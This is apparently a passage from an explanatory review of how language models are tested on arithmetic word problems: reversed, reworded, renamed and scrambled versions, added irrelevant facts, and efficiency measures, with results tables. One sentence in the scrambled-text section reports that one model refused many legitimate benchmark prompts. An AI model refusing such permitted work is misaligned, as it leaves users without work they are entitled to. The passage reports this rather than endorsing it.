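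Working backward was harder for nearly all of the models. In a forward problem, the model might be given the numbers of lions and monkeys in a zoo and have to find the total. In the reverse problem, it is given the total and the number of lions and must find the number of monkeys. On problems of medium difficulty, 17 of the 18 models did worse in reverse.

Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), a team mostly from Google DeepMind, made MathGAP harder in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*. They added nine types of statement, including "A eats 5 apples" and one in which two people swap all their apples. They also made versions with irrelevant sentences. The swap is a clever addition because it changes what both people have without using a number or a word like "more" or "gives" that suggests an operation. A solver that ignores it will go wrong at the next mention of either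 person.

With the new statements included and a maximum depth of 9, o1 and DeepSeek-R1 each scored 55%, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 35%, and GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two other models each scored 15%. These scores are generous, because each model had five tries at a problem and needed only one success. They are also imprecise, because there were only 20 problems. A score of 55% means 11 solved, and luck could easily account for a difference of 20 points.

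Mordig and colleagues returned to plain MathGAP problems in 2026 with small models that anyone can download. They tested each model before and after training it on generated problems with 1 to 5 steps. The training rewarded correct final answers. Each cell in the table gives accuracy on linear problems before and after training.

| Model | 6 steps | 10 steps | 11 to 18 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 16% → 87% | 5% → 60% | 3% → 27% |
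| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 70% → 98% | 62% → 94% | 44% → 87% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | 94% → 95% | 83% → 88% | 69% → 75% |

Qwen3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, solved most of the linear problems at the depths MathGAP used, with no special training. None of these studies tested the strongest models of 2026, but those models are unlikely to have trouble with ten comparisons in a row. It is less clear how they would do on large nonlinear problems in shuffled order, and the early scores on those problems don't indicate what current models can do.

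### What a decline with depth can reveal

Accuracy that falls as problems get longer can look like a sign of pattern matching, since a model that had learned the rules would supposedly apply them as reliably over ten steps as over two. Mordig and colleagues lean toward this reading when they suggest that lower accuracy on problems longer than those in training shows that models struggle to learn the underlying rules.

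But a model that tracks quantities and makes occasional mistakes will also become less accurate as problems get longer. If it has an independent 2% chance of a mistake at each step, it will get 82% of 10-step problems right (0.98 multiplied by itself ten times) and an average of 75% of problems with 11 to 18 steps. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B scored 83% on the 10-step problems and 69% on the longer ones. The second score is slightly lower than this calculation predicts, but the results are mostly consistent with tracking quantities and making occasional mistakes.

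The smallest Llama model is different. It solved 95% of one-step problems, and at that rate per step it should have solved about 60% of the 10-step problems, but it solved only 5%. Errors accumulating at that rate can't explain a gap that large. The model may have lost track of the quantities, or it may just have had difficulty with long answers, since it was also the only model that had real trouble following the required answer format.

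The shape of the curve is therefore more useful than the fact that it falls. Zhou and colleagues found that for many models, accuracy stays near 100% at first, then drops steeply and levels off near zero. Independent errors would lower accuracy from the first step onward. A flat start followed by a steep drop looks more like the model reaching a limit, which could be in its ability to keep track of quantities, find the right sentence in a long text, or write a long solution.

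Malek and colleagues blame several of these causes. In the models' answers to their tasks, they found mistakes in single steps, overlooked sentences and poor tracking of complicated states. They also thought some failures came from statements that are rare in ordinary word problems, such as the one about swapping apples. An accuracy score can't separate these causes, particularly because longer proofs nearly always mean longer texts. Mordig and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't try to separate proof length from text length.

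Later generators give researchers finer control. *LogiNumSynth* (2025) has separate settings for the number of things in the story, the depth of the reasoning and the difficulty of the arithmetic, so researchers can make the reasoning deeper while keeping the arithmetic easy.

### What templates cost

Generating problems from proof trees gives an exact answer key but produces unnatural text. MathGAP's part-whole questions, for example, begin with phrases like "If everyone sums up the phones that they have". Zhou and colleagues found that possessives such as "South Zoo's Penguin" could mislead models, so they changed them to forms like "Penguin in South Zoo". Otherwise, they would have counted some misreadings of these phrases as reasoning errors.

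The content is narrow too. GSM-∞ problems are set only in zoos, schools and film festivals. Llama 3.1 8B did about equally well in all three settings, so the choice of setting may not matter much, but three sets of templates by the same researchers can't represent the variety of stories people write. Templates also leave out ambiguity and unstated facts, so a model could do very well on MathGAP and still fail the problem about Zack's marbles.

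A model can also learn the style of the generated problems. After training on part-whole problems with up to 10 people, the 3-billion-parameter Llama improved from 10% to 87% on problems with 16 to 19 people. It may have learned to keep better track of long lists, or it may equally have learned that stories of this kind call for adding everything, a surface cue that is always reliable here. The improvement on linear problems is more impressive because adding everything doesn't work there. But the training and test problems came from the same generator, so it's unclear how much of the skill would carry over to stories written by people.

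A generated problem may be new while its sentence patterns are familiar to the model, which weakens the argument from novelty. Developers now have a reason to train models on these patterns, since generators easily produce training problems with known answers. The logic generator in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* was built for training. A high score on templated stories therefore means less if the model was trained on the same templates, and a low score may partly reflect a lack of such training.

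The MathGAP team decided against having a language model rewrite each story in natural prose, because a paraphrase might change the story's logic and make the answer key wrong. Reversing a single "more than" would be enough. The risk is much greater for long problems. If a model paraphrased 99% of sentences correctly, about 90% of 10-sentence stories would survive intact, but only 18% of 170-sentence ones would. Automated checks can help. *From Next-Token to Mathematics* used back-translation to catch errors in problems written by GPT-4, but some got through even in short problems.

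Stilted language is less of a problem when researchers compare two versions of the same story than when they report a single score. In the order test, both versions use the same stilted sentences, so the wording alone can't explain why a model solves one and fails the other. It could still make a model more sensitive to order than it would be with natural prose, where words like "before" and "meanwhile" help readers keep track of events.

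## Changing the wording, names, numbers or question

An invariance test changes a story without changing the correct method, for example by using new names, different wording or new numbers in the same places. A sensitivity test makes equally small changes that require a different calculation, such as asking about the other child or reversing who gives to whom.

| Edit to the shell problem | Calculation | Correct answer |
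|---|---|---|
| None | 12 + 5 − 4 | 13 |
| Ana and Ben become Mei and Omar | 12 + 5 − 4 | 13 |
| "Ana gets 4 shells from Ben" replaces the third sentence | 12 + 5 − 4 | 13 |
| The numbers become 10, 6 and 3 | 10 + 6 − 3 | 13 |
| The numbers become 20, 6 and 3 | 20 + 6 − 3 | 23 |
| The question asks about Ana | 12 + 4 | 16 |
| Ana gives Ben the 4 shells | 12 + 5 + 4 | 21 |

A model has to pass both tests. A program that always prints 13 gets the first four rows right and the last three wrong. A program that guesses a random number looks sensitive because its answer changes after nearly every edit, but its answer also changes when Ana is renamed Mei, which should make no difference.

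Ordinary collections of problems may lack the contrasting examples needed to show that a solver is relying on cue words. *Mapping to Declarative Knowledge for Word Problem Solving* (2017) reported that in existing datasets the verb "give" appeared only with subtraction, in both the training and test problems. A solver that had learned to subtract whenever it saw "give" got all of those problems right.

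### Wanted and unwanted effects

Stolfo, Jin and colleagues (2022) put both tests into one framework in *A Causal Framework to Quantify the Robustness of Mathematical Reasoning*. They treat a problem as a template plus a list of numbers. The template contains the arithmetic operations the story implies, plus surface wording that doesn't affect them. The numbers and the operations together determine the correct answer. In the shell problem, the numbers are 12, 5 and 4, the operations are an addition and then a subtraction, and the shells and the children's names are surface wording.

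In a good solver, the numbers affect the response only through the correct answer. If a problem that requires 12 + 5 − 4 is changed to require 10 + 6 − 3, the response should still be 13. If the response changes, the numbers must have affected it in some other way, perhaps because some of them are more common than others in the training text.

To measure this, the researchers compare P, the probabilities that a model gives to the possible answers before an edit, with P′, the probabilities afterward. With d as a measure of the difference between them, their experiments estimate four averages:

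```
total effect of the numbers   = average d(P, P') when new numbers change the answer
direct effect of the numbers  = average d(P, P') when new numbers keep the answer
total effect of the text      = average d(P, P') when new text changes the operations
direct effect of the text     = average d(P, P') when new text keeps the operations
```

The simplest choice for d is 1 if the model's most likely answer changes and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect solver then has total effects of 1 and direct effects of 0. The program that always prints 13 scores 0 on both kinds of effect, and the random guesser scores close to 1 on both. The important measure is therefore the gap between the total and direct effects. Even a large gap doesn't guarantee correct answers, since d is also 1 when a model's answer changes from 13 to 15 but should have changed to 16.

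The second choice for d uses the probabilities of the old correct answer, g, and the new one, g′:

```
d = 1/2 × [ (P(g) − P'(g)) / P'(g)  +  (P'(g') − P(g')) / P(g') ]
```

This picks up a model that has become more confident in the right answer but still prefers a wrong one.

Stolfo and colleagues took 437 templates with two numbers and 307 with three from ASDiv-A, MAWPS and SVAMP. They turned each question into an unfinished statement, such as "the number of trees that he will have is", and read the answer from the next token, so the models could not write any working. They initially tested thirteen models, ranging from small versions of GPT-2 to GPT-3.

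Most of these models changed their answers about as often when the correct answer stayed the same as when it changed. The second measure, based on probabilities, revealed a difference in GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters) that its most likely answers barely showed. Changing the numbers affected the model's probabilities about 1,000 times as much when the correct answer changed (the total effect) as when it stayed the same (the direct effect).

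The GPT-3 Davinci models were the exception. For Davinci-003, the total and direct effects differed by 84% for numbers and 76% for text. Changing the story but keeping the operations affected the Davinci models at least as much as changing the numbers but keeping the answer. Changing the numbers had the larger effect on the models without instruction training.

When the researchers changed the numbers in a problem but kept the correct answer the same, Davinci-003 gave a different answer 17% of the time on problems with two numbers and 87% of the time on problems with three, like the shell problem.

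The apparent collapse in robustness may mostly reflect low accuracy. A solver that had an independent 36% chance of getting each version right and never gave the same wrong answer twice would also change its answer 87% of the time. Doing two calculations without writing anything down is hard, and a model that followed the story perfectly could still get the arithmetic wrong.

The text edits have a different weakness, which is that they can change several features of a problem at once. In one pair of problems, the first has a shop ordering 6 cases of 17 T-shirts, and the second has 17 friends who each need 6 tickets for a roller coaster. The operation and the numbers are the same, but the names, objects, sentence structure and kind of situation all differ. If a model solves only one of the two, the result doesn't show which of these differences mattered.

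To check their framework, the researchers removed the question from each template. The total and direct effects became about equal, as they should if a model can only guess. The effects on complete problems therefore don't come from cues in the story alone, which had been enough for the older solvers that Patel and colleagues tested.

### New names and new numbers in GSM8K

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to longer problems and let models write out their working. The team, mostly from Apple, turned 100 test questions from GSM8K into templates. They marked the names and numbers as variables, listed the values each could take, and added conditions to keep the problems sensible, such as requiring a number to divide evenly. A program then filled in each template 50 times, producing 50 versions of the 100-question test.

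The team checked that the original values satisfied each template's conditions and produced the original answer. They also read 10 random samples per template and rechecked any question that fewer than two models had solved.

GSM-Symbolic tested 25 models. Scores varied between versions of the test, by more than 12 percentage points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini, although a later statistical reanalysis questioned how to interpret such spreads. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original 100 questions was more than one standard deviation from the average on the new versions, usually above it. The difference between the original score and the new average was negligible for GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B.

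The team then changed the names and numbers, separately and together. Changing only the names left the average close to the original score. Changing only the numbers lowered the average and made the scores more variable, and changing both had a larger effect.

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that GSM8K questions had leaked into the training data. This fits the results well, since a memorized answer is still correct when only the names change, but usually not when the numbers do. They also hypothesize more broadly that the models of the time couldn't reason logically and instead imitated reasoning steps from their training data.

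The name and number results are weaker evidence for that hypothesis. A model that understands the story but sometimes miscalculates would also be unaffected by new names, and it might do worse with new numbers if they made the arithmetic harder. The team tried to rule this out by keeping the numbers close to the original ranges and checking that the models could handle arithmetic of that size. That makes harder arithmetic a less likely explanation, but testing sums separately doesn't measure how often a model makes arithmetic mistakes in the middle of a long solution.

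The best models of 2024 were already close to passing this test. A different part of the paper drew the most attention: GSM-NoOp, which adds irrelevant facts to the problems.

### Do models find the same problems hard as children do?

Psychologists know of subtler features than names and numbers that make a problem harder for children without changing the arithmetic. Opedal and colleagues tested three of them in *Do Language Models Exhibit the Same Cognitive Biases in Problem Solving*. Because they generated the stories from MathWorld descriptions, they could make pairs that differed in one chosen feature. They made 500 pairs for each test.

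The first feature is whether the wording suggests the right operation. Suppose Alice has 5 apples and the question is how many Bob has. "Bob has 3 fewer apples than Alice" suggests subtraction, which is correct. "Alice has 3 more apples than Bob" means the same thing but suggests addition. Children do worse with the second wording, and psychologists call this the consistency effect.

The second is whether the story involves a transfer or a comparison. "Alice gave 3 apples to Bob" and "Bob has 3 fewer apples than Alice" can lead to the same subtraction, but young children find the transfer easier.

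The third is carrying, which makes 19 + 19 harder for children than 25 + 13. The paired problems in this test had different numbers but the same answer, as in Stolfo and colleagues' test for direct effects.

The table gives some of the accuracy scores, in percent, for models that wrote out their working.

| Model | Wording suggests right / wrong operation | Transfers / comparisons | Without / with carrying |
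|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B Chat | 66.8 / 38.6 | 69.6 / 40.8 | 72.4 / 71.0 |
| LLaMA 2 13B Chat | 67.0 / 28.6 | 79.4 / 48.0 | 73.8 / 78.6 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 61.8 / 33.6 | 83.4 / 52.0 | 78.6 / 75.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 85.4 / 71.6 | 98.2 / 83.8 | 97.0 / 94.6 |

The first two biases appeared in almost all of the models, but the carry effect did not. Among eight open models, each tested with and without written working, only two of the sixteen carry comparisons were significant at the 1% level. Both came from the base LLaMA 2 7B model, and their effects were in opposite directions.

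The drop for misleading wording is some of the best evidence in this line of work that models rely on surface cues. The two versions of each problem describe the same situation with the same numbers, but LLaMA 2 13B Chat solved less than half as many when the wording was misleading. The gap was much larger when the models wrote out their steps. Without written steps, though, all eight models solved less than a quarter of the problems, which left little room for a gap.

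The training data may explain the bias. In MAWPS, ASDiv-A and SVAMP, the researchers found 15 problems of this kind with helpful wording and only 3 with misleading wording. They also estimated there were 260 transfer problems of the relevant type and 18 comparison problems. The models' exact training data isn't publicly known, but if it was similar to these datasets, it contained far more problems in the easier forms.

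Still, as the paper points out, a solver can build a correct model of the situation and be slowed down by awkward wording. The consistency effect is evidence against a language model building something like a mental model only if the misleading version isn't much harder to understand. Wrong answers that fit the misleading word would help settle the question, but accuracy scores don't show which wrong answers the models gave.

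The researchers used GPT-3.5 Turbo to correct the grammar of their templates, and it sometimes replaced a misleading comparison with the equivalent helpful one. They took this as a sign of the bias and discarded those problems. But it is hard to turn "Alice has 3 more apples than Bob" into "Bob has 3 fewer apples than Alice" without getting the relation right, so the replacements may also be a sign that the model tracked how the quantities were related.

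The transfer result is weaker evidence of pattern matching because the two types of story differ in how much a model has to track. Each comparison introduces a new person, so a five-step comparison problem has six people in it, while a transfer problem can keep changing one person's total. A model that tracks quantities imperfectly should therefore do better on transfers. One model, the basic Mistral 7B with written working, instead did better on comparisons (58.8%) than on transfers (49.8%).

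### Rewording the problems a model got wrong

If unfamiliar wording causes mistakes, familiar wording should fix some of them. *Syntactic Blind Spots* (Williamson, Ji and Dwyer, 2025) tested this with five open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on GSM8K, SVAMP, ASDiv and MultiArith, another collection of arithmetic problems. For each question a model had missed, a program looked for a question with similar grammar that the model had answered correctly. Llama 3 8B then rewrote the missed question to resemble the correctly answered one, and the model that had missed it tried again.

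| Model | GSM8K accuracy before | After | Questions recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-7B | 24.0% | 35.7% | 154 |
| Mistral-7B | 48.3% | 59.7% | 151 |
| LLaMA-8B | 75.4% | 83.3% | 103 |
| Qwen-7B | 84.5% | 88.9% | 57 |

The researchers reworded only the questions that a model had missed, so accuracy could only go up. They couldn't find any correct answers that rewording would have made wrong. Qwen-7B got about 1,115 of the GSM8K questions right at first. If rewording had made it miss just 5% of those, its gain would have disappeared. Any change to a text will turn some borderline answers from wrong to right, and the experiment can't separate this effect from the benefit of familiar grammar.

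The rewriting also changed more than the grammar and, if anything, made the problems easier. One original problem has several sentences about Rachel's birthday and her family's arrival at the circus before it gives the price of a ticket. The new version is much shorter and leaves most of this out. The researchers checked 10 pairs by hand and judged that all of them kept their meaning, but that is a small sample of the well over a thousand recovered questions.

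Williamson and colleagues also argue that models fail more often on grammatically complex questions. Their complexity score has three parts: how much material separates grammatically linked words, how many grammatical expectations a reader has to keep open, and how many content words the problem has. They adjusted only the first two for length, so longer problems, which also tend to need more steps, score as more complex. On GSM8K, the missed questions had higher scores for all five models, but it is unclear from the score whether grammar caused the errors. On MultiArith, where the problems are more uniform, the missed questions had higher scores for only two of the five models.

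### Turning contest problems into stories

By 2026, the strongest models did so well on school problems that researchers were running similar tests on contest mathematics. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (*From Abstract to Contextual*, 2026) rewrote problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American high-school competition, and from MATH-500, another standard set. They tested 46 open models and 15 commercial ones.

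Each AIME problem has two rewritten versions. The first puts the abstract problem in a story, so that three unknown numbers might become the outputs of three parts of an energy system. This version is meant to need no extra reasoning. The second also uses a story, but hides some of the given conditions in small puzzles to make the problem harder. Instead of stating that there are 25 indicator lights, it might state that the lights form exactly 300 different pairs.

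Open models lost an average of 13 percentage points on the plain stories and 34 on the stories with hidden conditions. Commercial models lost 13 and 20 points, respectively. The scores below are for AIME 2025.

| Model | Original | Story | Story with hidden conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.0% | 80.0% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.7% | 73.3% | 53.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.3% | 56.7% | 50.0% |
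| Qwen3-32B | 70.0% | 54.4% | 45.0% |

Only the "Story" column measures invariance, because the last column combines a change of wording with extra mathematics. Each AIME set has only 30 problems and the commercial models had one attempt at each, so GPT-5's drop from 90% to 80% amounts to three problems. The average drop across so many models is much harder to attribute to chance. The researchers also made two more sets of stories from the 2024 problems and got similar results.

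The plain stories may be harder than the original problems. They average 133 words, and a solver has to work out the mathematics from a description before starting on it. Three experts checked that each story was equivalent to its original, but this is difficult. In one original problem, three numbers can each be at most 729. In the version with hidden conditions, they have to stay "below a certain threshold", which turns out to be 729. Read literally, this rules out 729 itself and changes the answer. The checking may also have favored some models, because a reviewer looked for ambiguities to fix when GPT-5 or Gemini failed a story.

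Cao and colleagues also had GPT-5 classify the errors that DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B made on stories after solving the original problems. In about 80% of cases, the model had set up the wrong mathematics. DeepSeek-R1, for example, read that a gear must not exceed six rotations per minute but didn't conclude that each rotation takes at least 10 seconds. Errors like this show that the model lacked the understanding of the situation that tracking is supposed to provide, but they don't suggest that it was following a particular surface cue.

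The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on ordinary problems, and it solved 50.4% of the original 2024 problems and 39.0% of the stories. When they trained it on a mixture of ordinary problems and stories, it solved 56.5% and 52.5%, respectively. Unfamiliarity with the story format evidently accounts for part of the gap, at least in a model of this size.

### Scrambled text

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) makes 13 far stranger changes to the same two AIME sets, all of which a program can reverse exactly. Some insert "not not" before adjectives and numbers or swap words for their opposites. Others reverse the order of the words, mix two problems letter by letter, or write the text in a zigzag across a grid. When the text needs decoding, the prompt explains how.

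GPT-5.4 lost an average of 3% across the transformations, and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. Open models did much worse, with average losses of 47% for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 53% for Nemotron-7B. Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52%, but mainly because it refused to answer many of the scrambled prompts. Counting these refusals as wrong answers would make it look like a poor reasoner.

Golikov and colleagues argue that the transformations keep the difficulty constant, since a person with pen and paper could undo them. The mathematics stays the same, but the model has to decode the text before it can start, which is hard for models that read tokens instead of single letters. Gemini solved 99% of the 2024 problems when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid, but only 65% when it ran up and down the columns. That difference has nothing to do with how the model reasons about quantities.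 The word substitutions are closer to an ordinary rewording test, and all the models handled them fairly well.

The best models' near-perfect scores are good evidence that these models don't depend on the usual look of a problem. The scores are weaker evidence against memorization, because all 13 transformations keep the original answer and the AIME answers are public. A model that decoded enough of the text to recognize the problem could recall its answer.

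An edit that changes the mathematics avoids this, but it is hard to make one without also changing the difficulty. Cao and colleagues tested their trained models on Math-Perturb, which has one version of each problem with superficial changes, such as new numbers, and another that changes the underlying mathematics. The 14-billion-parameter model trained on the mixture scored 88.2% on the first and 76.1% on the second. It may have applied the old methods to the changed problems, or those problems may just have been harder. In the shell story, by contrast, asking about Ana instead of Ben changes the answer and removes a step.

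## Adding facts that the answer does not need

Rewording tests change sentences that the solver needs. Researchers can instead keep those sentences and add others that don't affect the answer. A model that tracks quantities should give the same answer as before, while a model that relies on the numbers in the text may mistakenly use any added numbers.

In *Are Language Models Efficient Reasoners?*, Opedal and colleagues call a fact irrelevant if no shortest proof of the answer uses it. They measure a proof's length by counting the different statements in it, both facts from the story and quantities derived from them. The shortest proof that Ben ends up with 13 shells has five statements: the three sentences of the story, Ben's 17 shells before the gift and his 13 after it.

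Under this definition, a fact is irrelevant if no shortest proof uses it, even if a longer proof does. Suppose we add to the story that Dan started with 2 more shells than Ana and that Ben started with 3 more than Dan. A solver could go from Ana's 12 to Dan's 14 to Ben's 17, but that proof has seven statements instead of five, so the facts about Dan are irrelevant. Now suppose the extra fact is that Ana has 3 more shells than Ben after the gift. A solver could calculate Ana's 16 and subtract 3, which also takes five statements. Nobody needs this fact, but it isn't irrelevant, because one of the two shortest proofs uses it.

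Most additions are simpler than these. The table adds one fact at a time to the shell problem. The last column shows the answer from a crude solver that subtracts the number that goes with "gives" and adds all the others.

| Added fact | What it shares with the question | Correct answer | Every number used |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 13 | 13 |
| Ben has 6 marbles | The owner | 13 | 19 |
| Carla has 9 shells | The kind of thing | 13 | 22 |
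| Dana has 7 pencils | Neither | 13 | 20 |

With all three facts in the story, the crude solver would answer 35. The first two facts can also expose subtler mistakes. The marbles would mislead a solver that tracks owners but not what they own, and Carla's shells would mislead one that counts shells without checking whose they are.

The cue rule would still produce 13 with these facts added, though, because the new sentences contain neither "more" nor "gives". Ignoring such facts is therefore weak evidence of quantity tracking. Added facts can distinguish quantity tracking from the cue rule only if they contain cues. For example, adding "Dan has 2 more shells than Carla" would change the rule's answer to 15.

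### From one added sentence to several

*Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi et al., 2023) introduced GSM-IC, a set of GSM8K problems with one irrelevant statement added to each. The added statements lowered language models' accuracy. GSM-NoOp, from 2024, took a similar approach, although critics dispute whether its additions were irrelevant.

A single irrelevant sentence, such as "Carla has 9 shells", is a mild distraction because it doesn't lead to any further conclusion, so a solver only has to dismiss it once. A model may also have memorized the efficient solution to a GSM8K problem during training, which would help it ignore the added sentence.

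Anantheswaran, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Through the Noise*, often added several numbers to a problem. Under their rules, a new quantity must not depend on an existing quantity, share its physical unit, or reveal anything new about it. In one problem, a drawer holds 11 rulers and 34 crayons, Tim adds 14 rulers, and the drawer goes from 80% to 95% full. The question is how many rulers there are, so the percentages don't matter.

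The researchers wrote the test problems by hand, 60 simple and 73 complex, and called the dataset PROBLEMATHIC. On average, the twelve models they tested lost about 26% of their accuracy when the problems included irrelevant numbers. Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 93.7% to 78.6%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 91.7% to 73.5%, and Qwen-1.5 (72 billion parameters) from 73.4% to 42.9%.

The researchers prompted a language model to make the additions to training problems and to a modified version of GSM8K. Two of them graded 310 of the results. They judged that 49% followed the rules and another 27% were harmless, even though the new numbers had the same units or were closely related to the problem. In 18%, the addition stated a number that the solver should have had to calculate, as would happen if the shell problem said that Ben started with 17 shells. The remaining 6% changed the correct answer.

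A 6% error rate in the answer keys can account for some of the smaller effects. Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) fell from 65.4% to 60.0% on the modified GSM8K, and wrong answer keys alone would lower such a model's score by about 4 points. These errors can't explain Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fall from 94.8% to 80.3% when the prompt included one worked example.

Anantheswaran and colleagues also trained small models on problems with irrelevant numbers, using solutions that began with the numbers to ignore. Compared with training on ordinary problems, this raised accuracy on the distracting test problems by about 8 points on average, or about five more correct answers out of 60. One model, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, did slightly worse on the simple set.

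### Irrelevant facts that lead to further conclusions

Opedal and colleagues wanted distractions that a solver could reason about at length. They began with the backward method from MathGAP, which starts from an answer and works out the facts behind it. To add irrelevant facts, their program changed the owner, the kind of thing or both in the original answer, then ran the same method on the result. If the real question is about Ben's shells, the program might generate a second proof tree that ends in Dan's shells:

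> Carla has 9 shells. Dan has 2 more shells than Carla.

A solver can correctly conclude from these sentences that Dan has 11 shells, but this fact doesn't help answer the question about Ben.

The program made three versions of each problem: one with a single irrelevant fact, one with an irrelevant tree and one with three irrelevant trees. It then shuffled the irrelevant facts among the relevant ones, keeping events in the right order. The original problems needed between 2 and 13 steps, and the longest stories had about 30 facts.

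The researchers also varied whether the added facts had the same owner as the question, the same kind of thing, both or neither. A second number for the same owner and kind of thing could contradict the first, so the program used a similar name for the owner instead, such as "Bernhard's student" when the question was about Bernhard. When the kind of thing was different, it was still related, such as binoculars in a story about telescopes.

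Opedal and colleagues proved that the added facts can't combine into a shortcut to the answer, so the original proof remains the only shortest one. To get from Carla's shells to Ben's, a solver needs a fact that connects the two, such as a comparison between Carla and Ben. The program never adds one, and the solver could only derive one by first working out Ben's number, which is what the comparison was needed for.

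### Is the extra length to blame?

An added fact also makes the story longer, and length alone could cause mistakes. Opedal and colleagues therefore made matched controls for each version, with the same number of facts but all of them needed for the answer. Each control's longer proof contained the original proof.

Each of the four models tested had five worked examples in its prompt. The table shows accuracy in percent, first on the distracting problems and then on the controls.

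| Version of the problems | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | QwQ-32B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, nothing added | 65.0 | 52.8 | 63.4 | 99.4 |
| One irrelevant fact / control | 60.8 / 54.0 | 43.4 / 48.4 | 62.2 / 76.2 | 98.2 / 98.4 |
| One irrelevant tree / control | 52.6 / 58.6 | 35.6 / 40.2 | 58.7 / 72.2 | 98.0 / 98.6 |
| Three irrelevant trees / control | 41.0 / 52.4 | 23.5 / 30.6 | 50.1 / 65.4 | 97.6 / 98.6 |

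The controls are a demanding comparison because they require as much reading as the distracting problems and more calculation. A model that only had trouble with length should do at least as well on the distracting problems. Llama did so with one irrelevant fact, but in every other comparison the models did better on the controls. With three irrelevant trees, Llama scored 11 points below its control score and QwQ-32B scored 15 points below, so length can't explain the whole drop for either model.

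QwQ-32B did much better on the controls than on the shorter original problems, which suggests that something other than difficulty was affecting its scores. It may have run out of space under the 4,000-token limit, which is tight for a reasoning model. That would lower its accuracy, but it wouldn't by itself explain why the model did better on longer problems.

The distractions barely affected DeepSeek-R1. Its largest gap from a control was one percentage point, well within the margin of error, so by early 2025 at least one model was largely unaffected by quite elaborate distractions in plainly worded stories.

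The prompt may have made the smaller models easier to distract. The researchers print one of its five worked examples, and the solution uses every fact in the story. If the other four are the same, the prompt may have led the models to use every fact they were given.

### Counting the detours

Accuracy doesn't reveal whether a model ignored the irrelevant facts or reasoned about them and still got the right answer. Opedal and colleagues therefore matched the statements in a model's working with those in the proof tree and calculated its efficiency:

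```
efficiency = size of the shortest proof / size of the model's proof
```

This differs from counting tokens, because a model can state a necessary step in a long-winded way. Repeated statements count only once.

One of their problems asks how many parrots Eddie has. The shortest solution derives four quantities:

- Pieter has 20 parrots and gives away 6, leaving 14.
- Dennie has 19 and Dianna has 4, a difference of 15.
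- Edgar has more parrots than Pieter by that same difference, so he has 29.
- Edgar has 3 more than Eddie, so Eddie has 26.

The story also contains facts about keys, packets and crayons. Llama 3.1 8B began by calculating that Rahel has 122 keys, Winnah has 53 packets and Imogene has 151 crayons. It then did the calculations about parrots and correctly answered 26. It derived seven quantities when four were enough, for an efficiency of 4/7, or 57%. Including the facts it copied from the story, it made 17 different statements when 10 were enough, for an efficiency of 59%.

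The next table shows average efficiency, in percent, for problems with three irrelevant trees. Efficiency counts only derived quantities, so models don't lose points for mentioning that a fact is irrelevant.

| Model | Shares neither | Shares kind of thing | Shares owner | Shares both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.8 | 50.3 | 63.0 | 44.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 57.3 | 40.1 | 51.5 | 46.2 |
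| QwQ-32B | 77.1 | 63.8 | 72.2 | 63.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.4 | 67.7 | 77.3 | 67.8 |

These figures come only from problems that the models got right. DeepSeek-R1 had nearly perfect accuracy but still did a fair amount of unnecessary arithmetic when the irrelevant facts resembled the question. The scores for the two reasoning models are less precise, because those models didn't follow the required format and the researchers could match only their arithmetic expressions.

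When the researchers also counted facts copied from the story, Llama's efficiency ranged from 60.2% with no overlap to 34.0% when both features overlapped. In the second case, roughly two-thirds of its statements were unnecessary. It produced the shortest proof for only 15 of the 500 problems without overlap, and for none of the problems with both kinds of overlap. It also left out about 15% of the statements in the shortest proofs, so some of its solutions both included unnecessary statements and skipped steps.

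### A detour can be good tracking

Llama didn't need to calculate Rahel's keys to solve a problem about parrots, but doing so isn't evidence that it lost track of anything. It kept the keys, packets, crayons and parrots separate, and all three unnecessary calculations were correct despite the story's misleading wording. For example, the story stated that Anatola had 55 keys fewer than Rahel, and Llama correctly added 55 to Anatola's number to find Rahel's. A solver that followed the cue words would have got all three calculations wrong. This is only one example, but here the unnecessary calculations are better evidence of quantity tracking than a solution without them would be.

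The efficiency measure would also penalize a solver for tracking every quantity. In the original shell problem, a solver that updates both children's totals after the gift calculates Ana's 16, which a question about Ben doesn't need. Its efficiency is 2/3 if only derived quantities count. A model could get a perfect score by calculating only 17 and 13, which is also what the cue rule does.

The models did less unnecessary work when the added facts shared nothing with the question, so they must have been using the question to some extent to decide what to calculate. Opedal and colleagues suggest that models use overlap as a search heuristic for deciding which facts to pursue first. If the question is about Ben's shells, it makes sense to start with sentences that mention Ben or shells. In the parrot problem, looking only at sentences about parrots leads to the shortest proof, but Llama didn't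 do this.

Like the cue rule, this heuristic relies on surface features, but the word "shells" affects which facts the solver looks at, whereas the word "more" in the cue rule determines what the solver does with a number. A solver could choose facts by their wording and still track the quantities in them correctly.

Accuracy also fell when the added facts overlapped with the question. Facts about the same owner usually lowered accuracy more than facts about the same kind of thing, but facts about the same kind of thing lowered efficiency more for all four models. If wasted steps were the main cause of wrong answers, the two patterns should match. The difference suggests that wasted steps and wrong answers have partly different causes, although the comparison isn't exact because the efficiency scores leave out the problems that the models got wrong.

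The two smaller models tended to use depth-first search, following one line of reasoning to its end before starting another, rather than taking the first step along every line before going further with any. Opedal and colleagues describe this finding as preliminary.

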